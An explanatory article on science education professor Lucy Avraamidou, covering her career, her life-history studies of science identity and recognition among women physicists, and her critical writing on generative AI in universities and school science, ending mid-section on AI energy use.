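# Lucy Avraamidou: career, research on science identity, and writing on AI in universities

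## Education and career, from Pennsylvania State University to Groningen

Lucy Avraamidou is Professor of Science Education at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, where she directs the Center for Learning and Teaching of the Faculty of Science and Engineering. She mostly researches who comes to feel at home in science and who does not. Since 2023 she has also criticised how schools and universities adopt artificial intelligence (AI), first as a columnist for UKrant, the university's independent newspaper.

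Science education research is the study of how people teach and learn science in schools, universities, museums, science centres and community programmes. Some researchers study how pupils come to understand a particular idea, such as natural selection. Others study pupils' "identity", which in this field means how far a person sees themselves, and is seen by others, as someone who does science and belongs in it. When the University of Nicosia announced Avraamidou's move to Groningen, it described this more simply, as whether the young people she planned to study saw themselves as successful at learning science and as future scientists. Young people can see themselves as good at learning science without seeing themselves as future scientists. For example, a girl with high marks in physics may never picture herself as a physicist, and her teachers and relatives may not either.

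Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images or code on request. They matter to scholars of science education because they can write the explanations and lab reports that teachers set to find out what students understand. Avraamidou had some experience with AI before she began to write about it in public. In June 2023, the University of Groningen listed among her projects Generation AI, an EU-funded project that ran from 2020 to 2022 and began about two years before the release of ChatGPT. It helped teachers and pupils learn the basic principles of AI and become more critical users of technology. A larger project, MAMMOTH (2022 to 2025, with a budget of 3.3 million euros), aimed to develop tools for finding and reducing discrimination in AI systems.

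By October 2025 the University of Groningen had added INFINITE, on critical AI use in higher education, and ACT-AI, a European academy that prepares teachers for "effective AI Integration in education". ACT-AI is a little at odds with the criticism in her own writing. The announcement of her May 2026 talk, on the university's *GELIFES Seminars* page, lists "AI colonisation" among world crises, alongside climate change, military conflict and food shortages. A similar list in the announcement of her January 2026 webinar, on the university's *Webinar* page, includes the growing influence on education of AI and "Big Tech", the largest technology companies.

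### Penn State and the first studies of technology in teaching

Avraamidou trained as a primary school teacher before she became a researcher. She took her first degree, in elementary education, at the University of Cyprus in Nicosia, and then a master's degree at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), according to the author note to Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul's *Making the Case for the Use of Web-Based Portfolios* (2002). She held a Fulbright scholarship, an American award for international exchange, from 1999 to 2001, according to *Lucy Avraamidou*, a portrait in the University of Groningen's series on research fellows. Her doctorate, also from Penn State, is in curriculum and instruction with a specialisation in science education. The University of Groningen's research portal dates the award to 3 August 2003.

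As a doctoral candidate, Avraamidou listed three professional interests: web-based portfolios, "software scaffolding" (programs that support a learner through a task too hard to do unaided) and argumentation in science (backing a claim with evidence). All three appear in the papers she wrote with Carla Zembal-Saul, a former science teacher at Penn State who specialised in primary science. Avraamidou had already written her 2001 master's thesis on web-based portfolios.

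In teacher training, a portfolio is a collection of work in which a trainee documents how their teaching develops. Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul thought that paper portfolios captured little of the process of learning to teach, could end up favoring presentation over substance, and were a nuisance to copy and store. They proposed a web version with two parts. The first is a personal philosophy of science teaching, which the trainee revises over a semester, keeping three versions. The second is a collection of evidence from course assignments. The trainee links each claim in the philosophy to the evidence for it and to a statement justifying the connection.

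Putting the portfolios on the web was supposed to help in three ways. Trainees could look back at earlier versions and see how their views had changed. They could use links to connect theory and classroom experience in more than one order. Fellow trainees and instructors could also read the public pages and object to them. Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul acknowledged that research on web-based portfolios was limited, and one or both of them had written or co-written four of the seven works they cited at that point for the benefits. One of the four was their study of trainees who, over a semester, became more attentive to children's thinking and put more weight on teaching science as inquiry. That change could be due as much to the semester of teacher training as to the portfolio.

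They also asked what the technology contributed. In a study of these web-based philosophies, Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul found that the task brought out trainees' unstated theories of teaching and prompted the trainees to revise them. That result is clearer evidence for the value of the writing task than for the value of using the web. *Supporting Prospective Elementary Teachers in Developing Scientific Explanations Using 'Progress Portfolio'* (Haefner, Zembal-Saul and Avraamidou, 2002) compared two groups of trainee teachers on a life science course. Both groups kept insect cultures, framed testable questions, ran experiments and explained the results to one another. One group also used Progress Portfolio, a program designed to make students reflect on their inquiry as they go.

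For *Inquiry-Based Science*, Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul next followed two first-year primary teachers, under the pseudonyms Andrea and Jean, through three interviews and six videotaped lessons each. Andrea's pupils used measurements and a palaeontologist's letters to work out what kind of dinosaur they had. Jean's pupils tested Oobleck, a mixture of cornstarch, water and food colouring, to decide whether it was a liquid or a solid, then wrote a paragraph supporting a claim with their observations. Both teachers had children investigate and work with data, but only Jean taught them to argue from evidence in writing. Andrea did not ask her class to criticise results or claims.

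Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul traced Jean's habit to a university course called Using Technology to Enhance Science Learning, which had stressed building and communicating evidence-based claims. They credited the practice it gave in arguing from evidence, for which the technology was the setting. Andrea, as far as they could establish, had no comparable experience. The study is small, and the researchers had picked the teachers as contrasting cases, so the course is only a plausible explanation.

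The software in these early papers only stores, links and displays what a trainee has already thought and written. A generative system given the same assignment can write the philosophy for the trainee, but Avraamidou and Zembal-Saul considered writing it the useful part of the exercise.

### London and Cyprus

After her doctorate, Avraamidou worked as a research associate at the Center for Informal Learning and Schools at King's College London. Informal learning takes place outside lessons, for instance in a museum or at a science festival. She then joined the University of Nicosia, where she became associate professor, and was also a senior researcher at CARDET, a research centre in Cyprus. CARDET's profile, *Lucy Avraamidou, Ph.D*, described her as a qualitative researcher who studied how teachers learn, with a second interest in technology tools for science teaching in classrooms, outdoor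 settings, museums and zoos. The Groningen portrait dates her grants from the EU, the Cyprus Research Promotion Foundation and the United Nations Development Program to 2004–2015, which roughly dates this part of her career.

Before her recent criticism of AI, Avraamidou published research on classroom technology. Exaly's *Lucy Avraamidou* (2024), a citation database's list of 63 of her papers, includes articles on technology in support of argument in school science (2008), on Lego technologies in the training of primary teachers (2013), and on mobile devices that pupils used to collect data about plants (2016). It also includes reviews of research on mobile games (2014) and on augmented reality games (2015), in which a phone or tablet lays digital objects over a view of the real surroundings. In 2018 she published an article that considered Facebook as "a potentially valuable educational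 tool", though with a question mark.

The most cited item on the list, *The Role of Narrative in Communicating Science*, is from another line of work. Avraamidou wrote it with the science educator Jonathan Osborne about using stories to communicate science. It appeared in the International Journal of Science Education in 2009 and had 183 citations by February 2024. In the decade after it was published, she returned to the subject in articles on narrative in science centres, science fiction in the classroom, the stereotype of the mad scientist, and an exhibit built around a fictional emperor who believed only his own eyes. She later used stories as a research method too. In a University of Groningen profile from June 2023, she describes her main work as studying how people from under-represented groups come to identify with science, "with the use of narrative and life-history methods".

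After studying what new teachers know and believe, Avraamidou began studying their identity, or how they come to see themselves as teachers of science. She published a review article on science teacher identity in 2014 and an edited book on the same theme in 2016. She went to Groningen with a plan to study identity in children instead of teachers.

### The Rosalind Franklin Fellowship

The Rosalind Franklin Fellowship is a University of Groningen scheme for recruiting women to senior academic posts. It is named after the chemist whose research contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA but who did not share in the Nobel Prize for it. According to the university's *About the Fellowship* page, the scheme offers a five-year tenure-track position or a senior one, a start-up package and the freedom to develop a research line. The university says elsewhere that a successful fellow can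 become full professor within ten years. The scheme has had more than 120 fellows. The EU paid part of the cost for some years, aiming to close the gender gap at every career stage, according to its research database CORDIS. The scheme began in 2002 according to the University of Nicosia, but in 2003 according to Groningen.

Avraamidou was in the fellowship's 2015-2016 cohort. She was already an associate professor, and Groningen offered her a tenured post at that rank. The biography printed with her inaugural lecture, *Science is for everyone* (2023), gives 2016 as the year she joined. Her stated motivation for the fellowship was that there were too few scientists and that young people, especially girls, had no motivation to pursue scientific careers. This is partly an argument about labour supply, and it is absent from her 2023 profile, where she writes about widening participation in science,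 technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and about the people missing from those fields.

She planned to study whether out-of-school activities, such as museum visits, science cafés and festivals, change the science identities of children aged 10 to 14. Surveys would measure how the children saw themselves, whether an intervention such as working with young women scientists made a difference, and whether the effect varied with age, gender, family background and socioeconomic position. She would then use biographical interviews to look for reasons in the family, earlier schooling or society why a child held a strong or a negative view of themselves in science.

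### Professorship and present offices

The university's published profiles do not give the dates when Avraamidou became a full professor and director of the Center for Learning and Teaching, but a staff profile dated 20 June 2023 lists her in both positions. She gave her inaugural lecture, the public address with which a Dutch professor formally takes up a chair, on 15 September 2023, according to the University of Groningen's *Inaugural lecture Prof L. (Lucy) Avraamidou*. She rose from associate to full professor in at most seven years.

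The Center for Learning and Teaching supports the teaching staff of the science and engineering faculty. The University of Groningen's *About CLT* page lists four units. One trains lecturers and helps them redesign courses, another works on diversity and inclusion, a third runs an honours programme, and the fourth is the Institute for Science Education and Communication, which Avraamidou also heads. The centre's stated values include promoting "cutting-edge" teaching methods and technology tools. As its director, Avraamidou is therefore responsible for encouraging new technology in the faculty's teaching, while she publicly argues against much of what universities do with AI.

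The institute is the research arm, and in September 2026 it had three postdoctoral researchers and twelve PhD students. According to the University of Groningen's *Research* page, its work falls into two areas. Avraamidou leads STEM education and communication, and her colleague Mohammad Gharesifard leads citizen science. The centre takes doctoral students in AI in education, among other fields, and its displayed examples of completed theses include *Navigating through AI in education: towards a critical AI approach*.

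Avraamidou's most prominent office outside Groningen is the presidency of the European Science Education Research Association (ESERA). The University of Groningen's *L. (Lucy) Avraamidou, Prof*, her staff page as of January 2026, lists her term as 2023 to 2027. Researchers founded the association in Leeds in April 1995 to raise the quality of research and research training in the field and to represent those who work in it, according to the UIA's *European Science Education Research Association (ESERA)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations. The president leads its executive board. Its 2019 conference in Bologna drew 1,577 people from 58 countries, according to the University of Oxford's *Sibel Erduran elected President of ESERA*. Before her presidency, Avraamidou was international coordinator of the US-based National Association for Research in Science Teaching from 2016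 to 2019.

She was also lead editor of Cultural Studies of Science Education and associate editor of Studies in Science Education, both from 2018 to 2023, and associate editor of the Journal of Research in Science Teaching from 2020 to 2025. Editors choose reviewers and help decide what a journal publishes, so she had a say in what counted as good research on science education. Exaly lists four of her own articles in Cultural Studies of Science Education between 2019 and 2022, while she was its lead editor, and two in the Journal of Research in Science Teaching, in 2020 and 2022. Journals normally give an editor's own manuscript to a colleague to handle, but her roles are relevant to readers who treat publication in these journals as a sign of outside approval.

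## Research on who is recognised as a scientist

Much of Avraamidou's research is about why people who could do well in science leave it or never enter it. Her usual example is physics. In *I am a young immigrant woman doing physics*, Avraamidou (2019) noted that women make up 30% of STEM researchers worldwide but only 17% of those in physics. Yet she cites a comparison of 67 countries and regions in which girls did about as well as boys in school science, or better, in most places. Ability therefore explains little of the gap, and Avraamidou looks for an explanation in how people see themselves and how others see them.

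Her model of science identity comes from Carlone and Johnson (2007), who interviewed 15 successful women of colour during their undergraduate studies in science and again six years later. It has three components. Competence is knowledge and understanding of science. Performance is acting as a scientist in front of other people, such as by taking the lead in a laboratory. Recognition means that a person sees herself as a science person and that others do too.

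The 15 women in *Understanding the Science Experiences of Successful Women of Color* followed three paths. Some thought of themselves as research scientists. Others saw science as a way of helping people and defined recognition for themselves. A third group had what Carlone and Johnson call disrupted identities. They wanted recognition from scientists who mattered to them and often did not get it, partly because of their gender, ethnicity and race. All the women succeeded, so the study is evidence that a lack of recognition makes a career harder, but it can't show how many people give up for that reason.

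*Identities in/out of physics and the politics of recognition* (Avraamidou, 2022) describes a survey of 3,829 university students by Zahra Hazari and colleagues, which found that recognition was the strongest component of physics identity, and that physics identity was strongly correlated with choosing a career in physics. In another survey of more than 900 female physics undergraduates in the United States, high-school teachers were the most important source of recognition. These are correlations, and some of the effect may run the other way, since students who have already settled on physics probably get more encouragement from physics teachers.

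### From teachers to scientists

Avraamidou first used identity to study teachers. Her 2014 review covered 29 empirical studies published between 2001 and 2013 (Zhai, Tripp and Liu, 2024, *Science teacher identity research*). Twenty-seven of the studies treated identity as a useful way to understand how science teachers learn and develop, and described it as having many parts, which change with time and place. The other two were about women of colour in science, and are closer to what Avraamidou studied next.

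In the review, Avraamidou also called for research that treats identity as a process, follows more teachers for longer, and collects life histories. She asked how a teacher's identity affects what happens in the classroom, how different settings shape it, and how it relates to reforms of science teaching. Zhai and colleagues call the review foundational but criticise its search, which covered only selected journals and did not follow PRISMA, the standard protocol for systematic reviews. Avraamidou had warned that she had probably missed relevant work. Zhai and colleagues found 48 articles in their own search for studies published from 2000 to 2023. They concluded that the field still needed precise definitions of science teacher identity, without which researchers can't build a reliable instrument for tracking how it changes.

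In 2016 Avraamidou edited a book on science teacher identity that covered emotions, personal histories and "social markers" such as ethnicity, race and class. These topics became central to her work when she turned from studying teachers to studying scientists. Of the gaps she listed in 2014, she has worked mostly on the lack of life histories.

### Recognition, intersectionality and emotion

Avraamidou set out her theory in the article *Science identity as a landscape of becoming*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. She proposed using intersectionality to rethink recognition and emotions, and she applied this approach in her studies of physicists.

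Avraamidou's argument starts from the fact that recognition depends partly on other people. A student may be sure that she is a physicist, but she also needs teachers, colleagues and later her own students to treat her as one, and they judge her partly by what they expect a physicist to look like. Avraamidou considers recognition political because these expectations come from social norms and cultural values. She also draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that people can be harmed when others hold a demeaning picture of them, to the extent that they come to believe it.

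The research uses the concept of intersectionality because expectations about who can be a scientist rarely concern one trait at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in 1989 to show that American law dealt badly with workplace discrimination against Black women that came from race and gender together. Similarly, a physics department might welcome women and Muslims in general but still not take a woman in a headscarf seriously as a physicist, which would not be visible in a study that only compared women with men.

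Emotions are part of Avraamidou's account because people respond to the recognition they perceive. She borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of *perezhivanie*, or lived experience, in which thinking and feeling are inseparable. A cold look from a stranger may do lasting damage to one person's sense of belonging but not to another's. Misrecognition, in this account, can make people feel like outsiders, lead them to hide part of themselves at work, and in some cases contribute to their leaving. For researchers, a feeling of misrecognition is good evidence of what someone went through but weaker evidence of what other people thought.

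### Amina

The 2019 study, printed in the Journal of Research in Science Teaching in 2020, has one participant, a physicist whom Avraamidou calls Amina. She was 35, wore a hijab and taught physics at a university-level institution in Western Europe. She grew up in Turkey in a working-class family from the country's Kurdish east. Her father was a barber, and her mother had not attended primary school.

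Avraamidou interviewed Amina three times, for about an hour and a half each, about her childhood, studies and present work. She also drew on emails, informal conversations and observations at Amina's workplace over a year and a half. She then labelled the material line by line, mostly in Amina's own words, and grouped the 380 labels under five identities: science, religion, gender, ethnic status and social class.

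Amina had less trouble showing competence than gaining recognition. She graduated in the top 5% of her class and went on to a doctorate in the United States. At 17, she was choosing between biology and chemistry, and thought physics was too hard although she did very well in it. Her physics teacher, a family friend who also wore a hijab, asked why she did not choose physics and told her she was smart enough. "I was persuaded!" Amina recalled. She already had the marks, and recognition from someone she trusted and could identify with made the difference.

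Turkish rules then disadvantaged Amina because of her religion. Graduates of religious high schools lost points in the university entrance examination if they applied to study anything but religion. Without that rule, Amina thought, she would probably have chosen medicine or engineering. At university she had to take off her headscarf every morning because the law banned it, while religious men could walk in without anyone noticing their faith. This is the clearest case of intersectionality in the study, because neither gender nor religion alone explains how she was treated. It is also the best documented, since it rests on a public law rather than Amina's impression of what others thought.

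In the United States, she had a large Turkish religious community around her and felt that her research group saw her as a competent physicist, but a fellow graduate student asked how she could be both a physicist and a Muslim when all the physicists he knew were atheists. In Western Europe, where she was the only Muslim in her department, she felt that students stereotyped and ignored her. She did not attribute this to her religion alone, telling Avraamidou, "It's all of me."

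Amina's faith stayed much the same in all three places, but the way people treated it changed. That counts against the idea that Islam and physics are incompatible. *Effect of culture on women physicists' career choice* (Moshfeghyeganeh and Hazari, 2021) also gives evidence against this idea, from interviews with seven women who taught physics at American universities and came from Muslim-majority countries. By Avraamidou's account, these women had not grown up with the idea that physics is for men, and some had benefited from single-sex schooling. Their femininity and their physics had not been in conflict. Turkey also has a Muslim majority, so Amina's trouble there shows that a country's law and politics matter as well as its religion.

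Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. Avraamidou looks at how Amina "performs" her gender, meaning how far her behaviour fits what people expect of a woman. She suggests that Amina may be performing in a more masculine way when she smiles with pride at being thought clever, in a feminine way when she feels like an outsider among men, and in a less feminine way when she laughs about a supervisor who went easier on her because she was a woman. Almost any reaction would seem to fit one label or the other. Amina was surprised by some of the interpretations, including those about exclusion and otherness, but did not object to them.

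Avraamidou's explanation of why Amina left physics is also open to question. Avraamidou (2021), writing in *Physics*, a magazine of the American Physical Society, reported that Amina had left academia after four years as a lecturer because her intersecting identities "continually positioned her as an outsider". In her last interview for the earlier study, Amina had given a more concrete reason for thinking of leaving. She wanted children soon and did not believe anyone could be both a good scientist and a good mother given the demands of academic work. Avraamidou would count motherhood as one of these identities, but a university that wanted to keep people like Amina would need to know whether to address working hours or prejudice first.

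### Maxine, Sahira and Zehra

For the 2022 study, Avraamidou compared three women she had chosen for their strong records in physics, so that differences in recognition would not simply reflect differences in ability. Maxine was a 52-year-old white single mother from an upper-class family. Sahira was a 19-year-old undergraduate from a working-class family in India. Zehra was a 35-year-old Muslim physics lecturer from Turkey.

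Maxine had recognition from the start. Both her brothers went into science or engineering, and her father changed the heroes of her bedtime adventure stories into girls. Her teachers thought physics was the obvious choice for her. At university she was one of two women among a hundred students, and a female teaching assistant, an outspoken feminist, kept them from feeling completely out of place. Her difficulties came much later, when she was leading a research group. She was expected to work 70-hour weeks, and no policy let her take her two children along when she travelled. She gave up research for a teaching post.

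Sahira's mother wanted her to study science so that she would never have to depend on a man. One of her teachers in India used her good answers to shame the boys in the class, and another told her she was really good at physics and should go abroad. In Europe she got the highest grades. Other students recognised her competence but attributed it to her ethnic group, saying that Indians are smart. As the only student of colour in her classes, Sahira did not feel she belonged.

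Sahira's case also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of identities that act together. Avraamidou first names gender, ethnicity and race as barriers to Sahira's sense of belonging. Later in the same article, she writes that ethnic identity does not seem to be a factor, perhaps because more than a third of the university's students come from abroad. Either reading is possible, and an interview with one student is not enough evidence to choose between them.

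Zehra's parents thought physics meant physical therapy. But they did not oppose her choice, and Avraamidou treats this as a form of recognition. Where families usually oppose such a choice, silence may well feel like support. The concept becomes rather loose, though, if it includes parents who did not know what their daughter was studying. Zehra later found it harder to gain recognition from students. When she led a class with a male colleague, the students kept talking until he asked them to stop.

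Zehra and Amina were both 35, came from Turkey, held American doctorates and taught physics in the same part of Europe. Each chose physics after encouragement from a female teacher who wore a hijab. Avraamidou does not state whether they are the same person. Until that is clear, the two studies are best counted as covering three women rather than four.

The 2022 article also raises a doubt about recognition itself. If established physicists decide who counts as a physicist, women who want recognition must seek it from the people and institutions that have kept them out. Avraamidou takes this objection from the philosopher Kelly Oliver, who argued that recognition granted by a dominant group strengthens that group's power. In response, she calls for a more radical idea of recognition that obliges people to act on what they recognise. Her practical proposals are more conventional and include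 mentoring, visible role models from minorities, and programmes to change how schools and universities recognise women.

She also argues that no more programmes are needed to attract women to physics, because the problem is keeping them there. Her study can't show this, since all three participants had chosen physics. The global figures she cites at the start of the article suggest otherwise, because women's representation drops most between high school and university, when students decide whether to study physics at all.

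### What a few life histories can show

A life history can show how one event led to another and reveal obstacles that nobody thought to ask about. A questionnaire with boxes for gender and religion would probably have missed the morning routine with the headscarf, or a compliment that credits a student's marks to her nationality. A single case is also enough to refute a universal claim, such as that no devout Muslim woman would choose physics. It cannot show how common an experience is, or whether someone would have stayed in physics if people had treated her differently. For that, researchers would need to compare these women with men in the same departments and with women who never took up physics.

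The method also relies on memory and on trust between researcher and participant. Avraamidou was a friend of Amina's and held the first interview over dinner at her own home. In the later study, Maxine and Zehra were colleagues at her university and Sahira was a former student. People may tell a friend things they would keep from a stranger, and they may also know what interests her. Avraamidou acknowledges that she has no data on how other people actually saw Amina during the years in Western Europe.

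Avraamidou responds to such objections that she never set out to give an objective or representative account. She describes each woman and her surroundings in detail so that readers can judge whether the findings apply elsewhere. An outside researcher also independently analysed a fifth of Amina's data and, for the later study, all the data on one of the three women. The participants could read and correct Avraamidou's interpretations. These checks are sensible precautions against misquotation and careless coding, but they do not address the choice of participants or what the participants have forgotten.

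Most of her claims stay within those limits, but a few go beyond them. A large British study found that children were more likely to want a future in science if their families had "science capital", such as parents with scientific jobs and visits to museums. Avraamidou writes that her own findings contradict this, because Zehra and Sahira had less science capital and persisted through resilience. But the British result is about likelihood, so it is compatible with some determined people persisting in science without such family advantages.

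Avraamidou also cites several studies as evidence that women's absence from science is "solely due to structural barriers". But in the Hazari survey of 3,829 students, those with a stronger physics identity cared less about having time for themselves and their families. Avraamidou sees the influence of stereotypes and cultural expectations in this difference. She may be right, but the correlation does not show how much of it comes from those influences rather than from what people would want anyway.

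A 2023 review of 198 articles on learners' science identity found that small interpretive studies are common in this field. Avraamidou also co-wrote one, *Life-Experiences of Female Students in Physics* (Heeg and Avraamidou, 2021), which used several case studies to examine which experiences were critical to female students' paths in physics. Her studies are most useful alongside the surveys, which show that recognition and career choice are associated in thousands of students but provide little detail about what recognition consists of.

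### Who is allowed in science

People's beliefs about what science is may be part of the problem. In *Who aspires to be a scientist/who is allowed in science?*, Avraamidou and Schwartz (2021) connect identity to the "nature of science", the term science education researchers use for the characteristics of scientific knowledge and how scientists produce it. They argue that schoolbooks and the media present science as a set of absolute facts produced by a fixed method, free of culture and creativity. Decades of research have found that students and teachers picture the scientist as a dishevelled white man, alone in a laboratory.

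Someone who values her religion, culture or creativity may conclude that she has to give these up to become a scientist. She may also come to doubt that scientific claims have much to do with her. Avraamidou and Schwartz want to change how science is presented rather than expect her to change. They want schools to teach that scientists choose what to observe and how to interpret it, and that their society and its politics influence those choices.

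This could seem to help people who dismiss science as mere opinion. The article appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its authors were worried about such people. They reply that the usual picture of science leaves the public exposed, because people who expect final truths do not know whom to believe when the advice changes from week to week. That is a reasonable argument, but the article is theoretical and does not test whether such teaching increases trust in science or brings in new kinds of students. Amina's history supports only part of the argument. She liked physics for its difficulty and breadth, and described no clash between physics and her faith, though the fellow student who thought physicists had to be atheists saw one.

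By the time of her inaugural lecture, Avraamidou's interests had widened beyond who becomes a scientist. In the lecture, she used "possible selves" to mean the chance for anyone to become scientifically literate and to use scientific knowledge critically in everyday decisions, such as what to eat or how to use water and land. On this view, a person can belong in science without working in it. By "possible futures" she meant more sustainable and just societies, which depend on how people get along with animals, plants, machines and robots. Her later work covers queer people in STEM and, in 2025, the role of critical imagination in teacher education.

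## First writing on AI, 2023 to 2024

Avraamidou first wrote publicly about AI in her newspaper column, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She then published a literature review with a colleague and, in 2024, a commentary for other researchers in science education. In the commentary, she repeats several objections from that first column.

### The UKrant columns

In *ChatGPT is amazing and everything that's wrong with the world* (24 January 2023), Avraamidou described playing with ChatGPT for a few days. In less than a minute it gave her two reference letters, a syllabus for a new course and a bibliography, and she was "more than impressed". Some answers were weaker. When she asked why scientists don't trust AI, it replied only that some may trust it and others may not. She did not mention checking whether the works in the bibliography existed, although chatbots then often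 invented references.

She thought it delusional to pretend that the technology would not revolutionise higher education. It raised questions about whether students still need to learn to write, whether grading their writing makes sense, and how many university staff would lose their jobs. But she objected that AI lacks empathy, compassion, morality and integrity, which she considers central values for a university. Of her examples, this matters less for a bibliography, which mainly needs to be accurate, than for a reference letter, which should come from someone who knows the student. In the terms of Avraamidou's own research, such a letter is a form of recognition, because a teacher vouches for the student's place in science. She did not make that connection in the column, though it would have made her objection more precise.

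Her other objection concerned workers in Kenya, who read and labelled descriptions of murder, rape, child abuse and torture so that ChatGPT would produce less harmful text. She relied on a TIME investigation, whose reporters had seen payslips and internal documents. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour from Sama, the firm OpenAI had hired. Avraamidou was right about the pay, but she wrote that 50,000 workers had earned less than two dollars an hour and suffered mental breakdowns. The 50,000 is Sama's estimate of how many people it has helped out of poverty in all its work, not a count of those who labelled text for OpenAI. Sama also labelled data for Google, Meta and Microsoft, so a university that gave up ChatGPT for this reason would also have to reconsider much of its other software.

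Avraamidou ended by asking how universities could resist supporting the companies behind ChatGPT, rejecting the question of how universities should use it. This resistance was also a theme of the open letter she sent with Guest, van Rooij and colleagues (2025).

Avraamidou's column of 13 June 2023, *Big Tech will NOT save us*, is mostly about universities. She had attended a meeting of ENLIGHT, a coalition of European universities that wants to transform higher education. By her account, the panel discussed competition, talent and profit. She came away with the message that universities should work closely with industry because technology companies, "especially AI", are leading the future, and that students are customers to be prepared for the labour market. She calls a university run this way the neoliberal university. During the panel, she thought about refugees drowning in the Mediterranean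 and the Netherlands' colonial past, and wondered why nobody brought up such things.

Avraamidou wrote little about AI itself in the column, but it contains an idea she later applied to science education, that industry has come to decide what education is for. The column also differs from her fellowship application, in which she was concerned about a shortage of scientists. As a remedy, she proposed in 2023 that the social sciences and humanities would "save us" by offering other ideas of success. She gave no more evidence for this than the panel, by her account, had given for its faith in industry.

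Her last column for UKrant, *Farewell, in hope*, appeared on 11 December 2023. She had written 24 pieces in about a year, each limited to 500 words, and said her purpose was "to re-imagine science and education for more hopeful futures". She listed issues she considered inseparable from science and education, including climate change, internationalisation, polarisation and, last, "AI hype". She refused to entertain readers or pretend to be neutral, and borrowed the phrase "stay with the trouble" from the feminist scholar Donna Haraway. The columns are therefore a good guide to what worried her, but were never meant as a balanced assessment of AI. She said she was leaving to make room for other voices, after a woman at her gym recognised her from the newspaper and she realised how much influence the column had.

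### A review of AI in school science

Her most systematic early work on AI is *The use of Artificial intelligence in school science* (Heeg and Avraamidou, 2023), a literature review written with Dagmar Heeg, her co-author on the earlier study of female physics students. They asked which AI applications schools used in science lessons, what content the applications were used to teach, and how they affected teaching and learning. They reviewed 22 studies from 2010 to 2021. They found earlier reviews of AI in education generally, but none devoted to science.

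The 22 studies involved nine types of application:

- automated assessment, which scores pupils' work
- automated feedback
- learning analytics, which look for patterns in data about how pupils work
- adaptive learning systems, which adjust the material to the pupil
- intelligent tutoring systems, which guide a pupil through a problem
- multilabel text classification, which sorts written answers into several categories at once
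- a chatbot
- expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists
- mind-wandering detection, which estimates when a pupil has stopped paying attention

Most of the applications were for geoscience or physics. They helped pupils build knowledge or develop skills, and the studies reported effects on achievement, argumentation skills, the experience of learning, and teaching. With nine types of application spread over 22 studies, there was little evidence about any one type. *The impact of artificial intelligence on scientific practices* (Erduran and Levrini, 2024) describes a review by Jia and colleagues that found 76 studies from 2013 to 2023 but covered a wider range of technology, including educational robots.

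Heeg and Avraamidou also found that researchers had not examined how pupils and teachers experienced AI in science lessons, had paid too little attention to ethics and bias, and had done too little work across school subjects. The first gap concerned people's experiences, which Avraamidou had long studied in physicists. A test score can show that a tutoring system helped a girl with mechanics, but not whether she came away thinking that physics was for other people.

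The review came out in October 2023, when teachers were already arguing about ChatGPT, but every study in it predates ChatGPT's release. Most of the applications scored or sorted work that a pupil had done, or suggested the next step, whereas ChatGPT can do the work itself. The review shows that schools had little research on ethics or classroom experience to draw on when generative AI arrived, but neither the effects it reports nor the gaps it identifies are evidence of whether generative AI helps pupils learn science or harms them.

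### "AI colonization"

*Can we disrupt the momentum of the AI colonization of science education?* (2024) is the best-known statement of Avraamidou's position. She uses "AI colonization" to mean that the AI industry is beginning to set the aims and methods of science teaching. The University of Groningen's list of her publications also includes work on young children's understanding of AI.

Broadly, she argues that AI systems are biased and use a lot of energy, and that the companies selling them are setting the agenda for education. She also argues that people learn with others and through their bodies and senses, while AI tends to standardise thinking. She concludes that science educators should interrupt the rush to adopt these systems and work towards a "feminist AI" instead.

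The premise about bias is closest to the 2023 review, but the review supports it only indirectly, since it found that researchers had neglected bias, not that the tools were biased. The premise has other support, though, and even researchers who favour AI in science lessons accept the risk. Zhai and Crippen (2026), in *The Landscape of AI in Science Education*, warn that a tool trained mostly on data from affluent or high-performing schools may give other pupils inaccurate feedback or make faulty predictions that affect their placement. They add that excessive caution and mistaken accusations of bias can also widen gaps by keeping some groups from using tools that would help them.

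Avraamidou first claimed that industry sets the agenda in her column about ENLIGHT. Zhai and Crippen unintentionally give this claim some support. They describe changes in the goals, procedures, materials, assessment and outcomes of science education, and justify them partly by what employers want and by graduates' need to succeed in workplaces full of AI. Avraamidou complains of something close to this, but they regard it as progress. However, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science Education Research*, which Zhai and Crippen also co-authored, found that AI so far serves to "continue the paradigm of science education rather than redefining it". If that finding is right, "colonization" is too strong a word for what had happened by then, at least in research. Companies also don't act alone, since the EU funded Generation AI, one of Avraamidou's own projects.

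The premise that learning is social and embodied draws on her identity research. Amina, for example, chose physics because a teacher she trusted encouraged her. A chatbot can produce the same encouragement, but it does not know the pupil, and she has little reason to feel that a physicist has accepted her. Pupils also learn science by handling things, as Jean's class did with Oobleck. This is a good argument against replacing teachers or practical work with AI, but a much weaker one against a teacher who uses AI to draft a worksheet and spends the time saved talking to pupils. Classroom research could show whether teachers use the time that way, but the 2023 review found that such research was missing.

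The premise about standardised thinking resembles her earlier criticism, with Schwartz, of schoolbooks that present science as absolute facts. A chatbot that gives thousands of pupils the same confident explanation could reinforce that view of science. Zhai and Crippen share the concern and note that AI can reduce the uncertainty and debate that scientific inquiry depends on. They also expect AI to adapt lessons to each pupil's language, interests and pace, which would make teaching less uniform. Both could happen at once, with pupils working at different speeds towards much the same answer. Researchers could test this by comparing the range of explanations pupils write with and without AI, but neither Avraamidou's identity studies nor the review did so.

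Her alternative is "feminist AI". Feminist scholars of technology generally use such terms for systems that people design and judge by asking who benefits, whose knowledge counts and who does the unseen work, such as the labelling in Kenya. These questions are useful for assessing a product before a school buys it, but they are incomplete as a plan. If technology companies set the agenda because they have the money and the computers, a feminist alternative will need to get both from somewhere else.

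### The energy premise

Her premise about energy is the easiest to test, because researchers have published many new estimates since 2024. Many of the warnings circulating when she wrote relied on two comparisons from late 2023. One was that making an image with AI takes as much energy as charging a phone, and the other was that a Google search engine run like ChatGPT would need as much electricity as Ireland.

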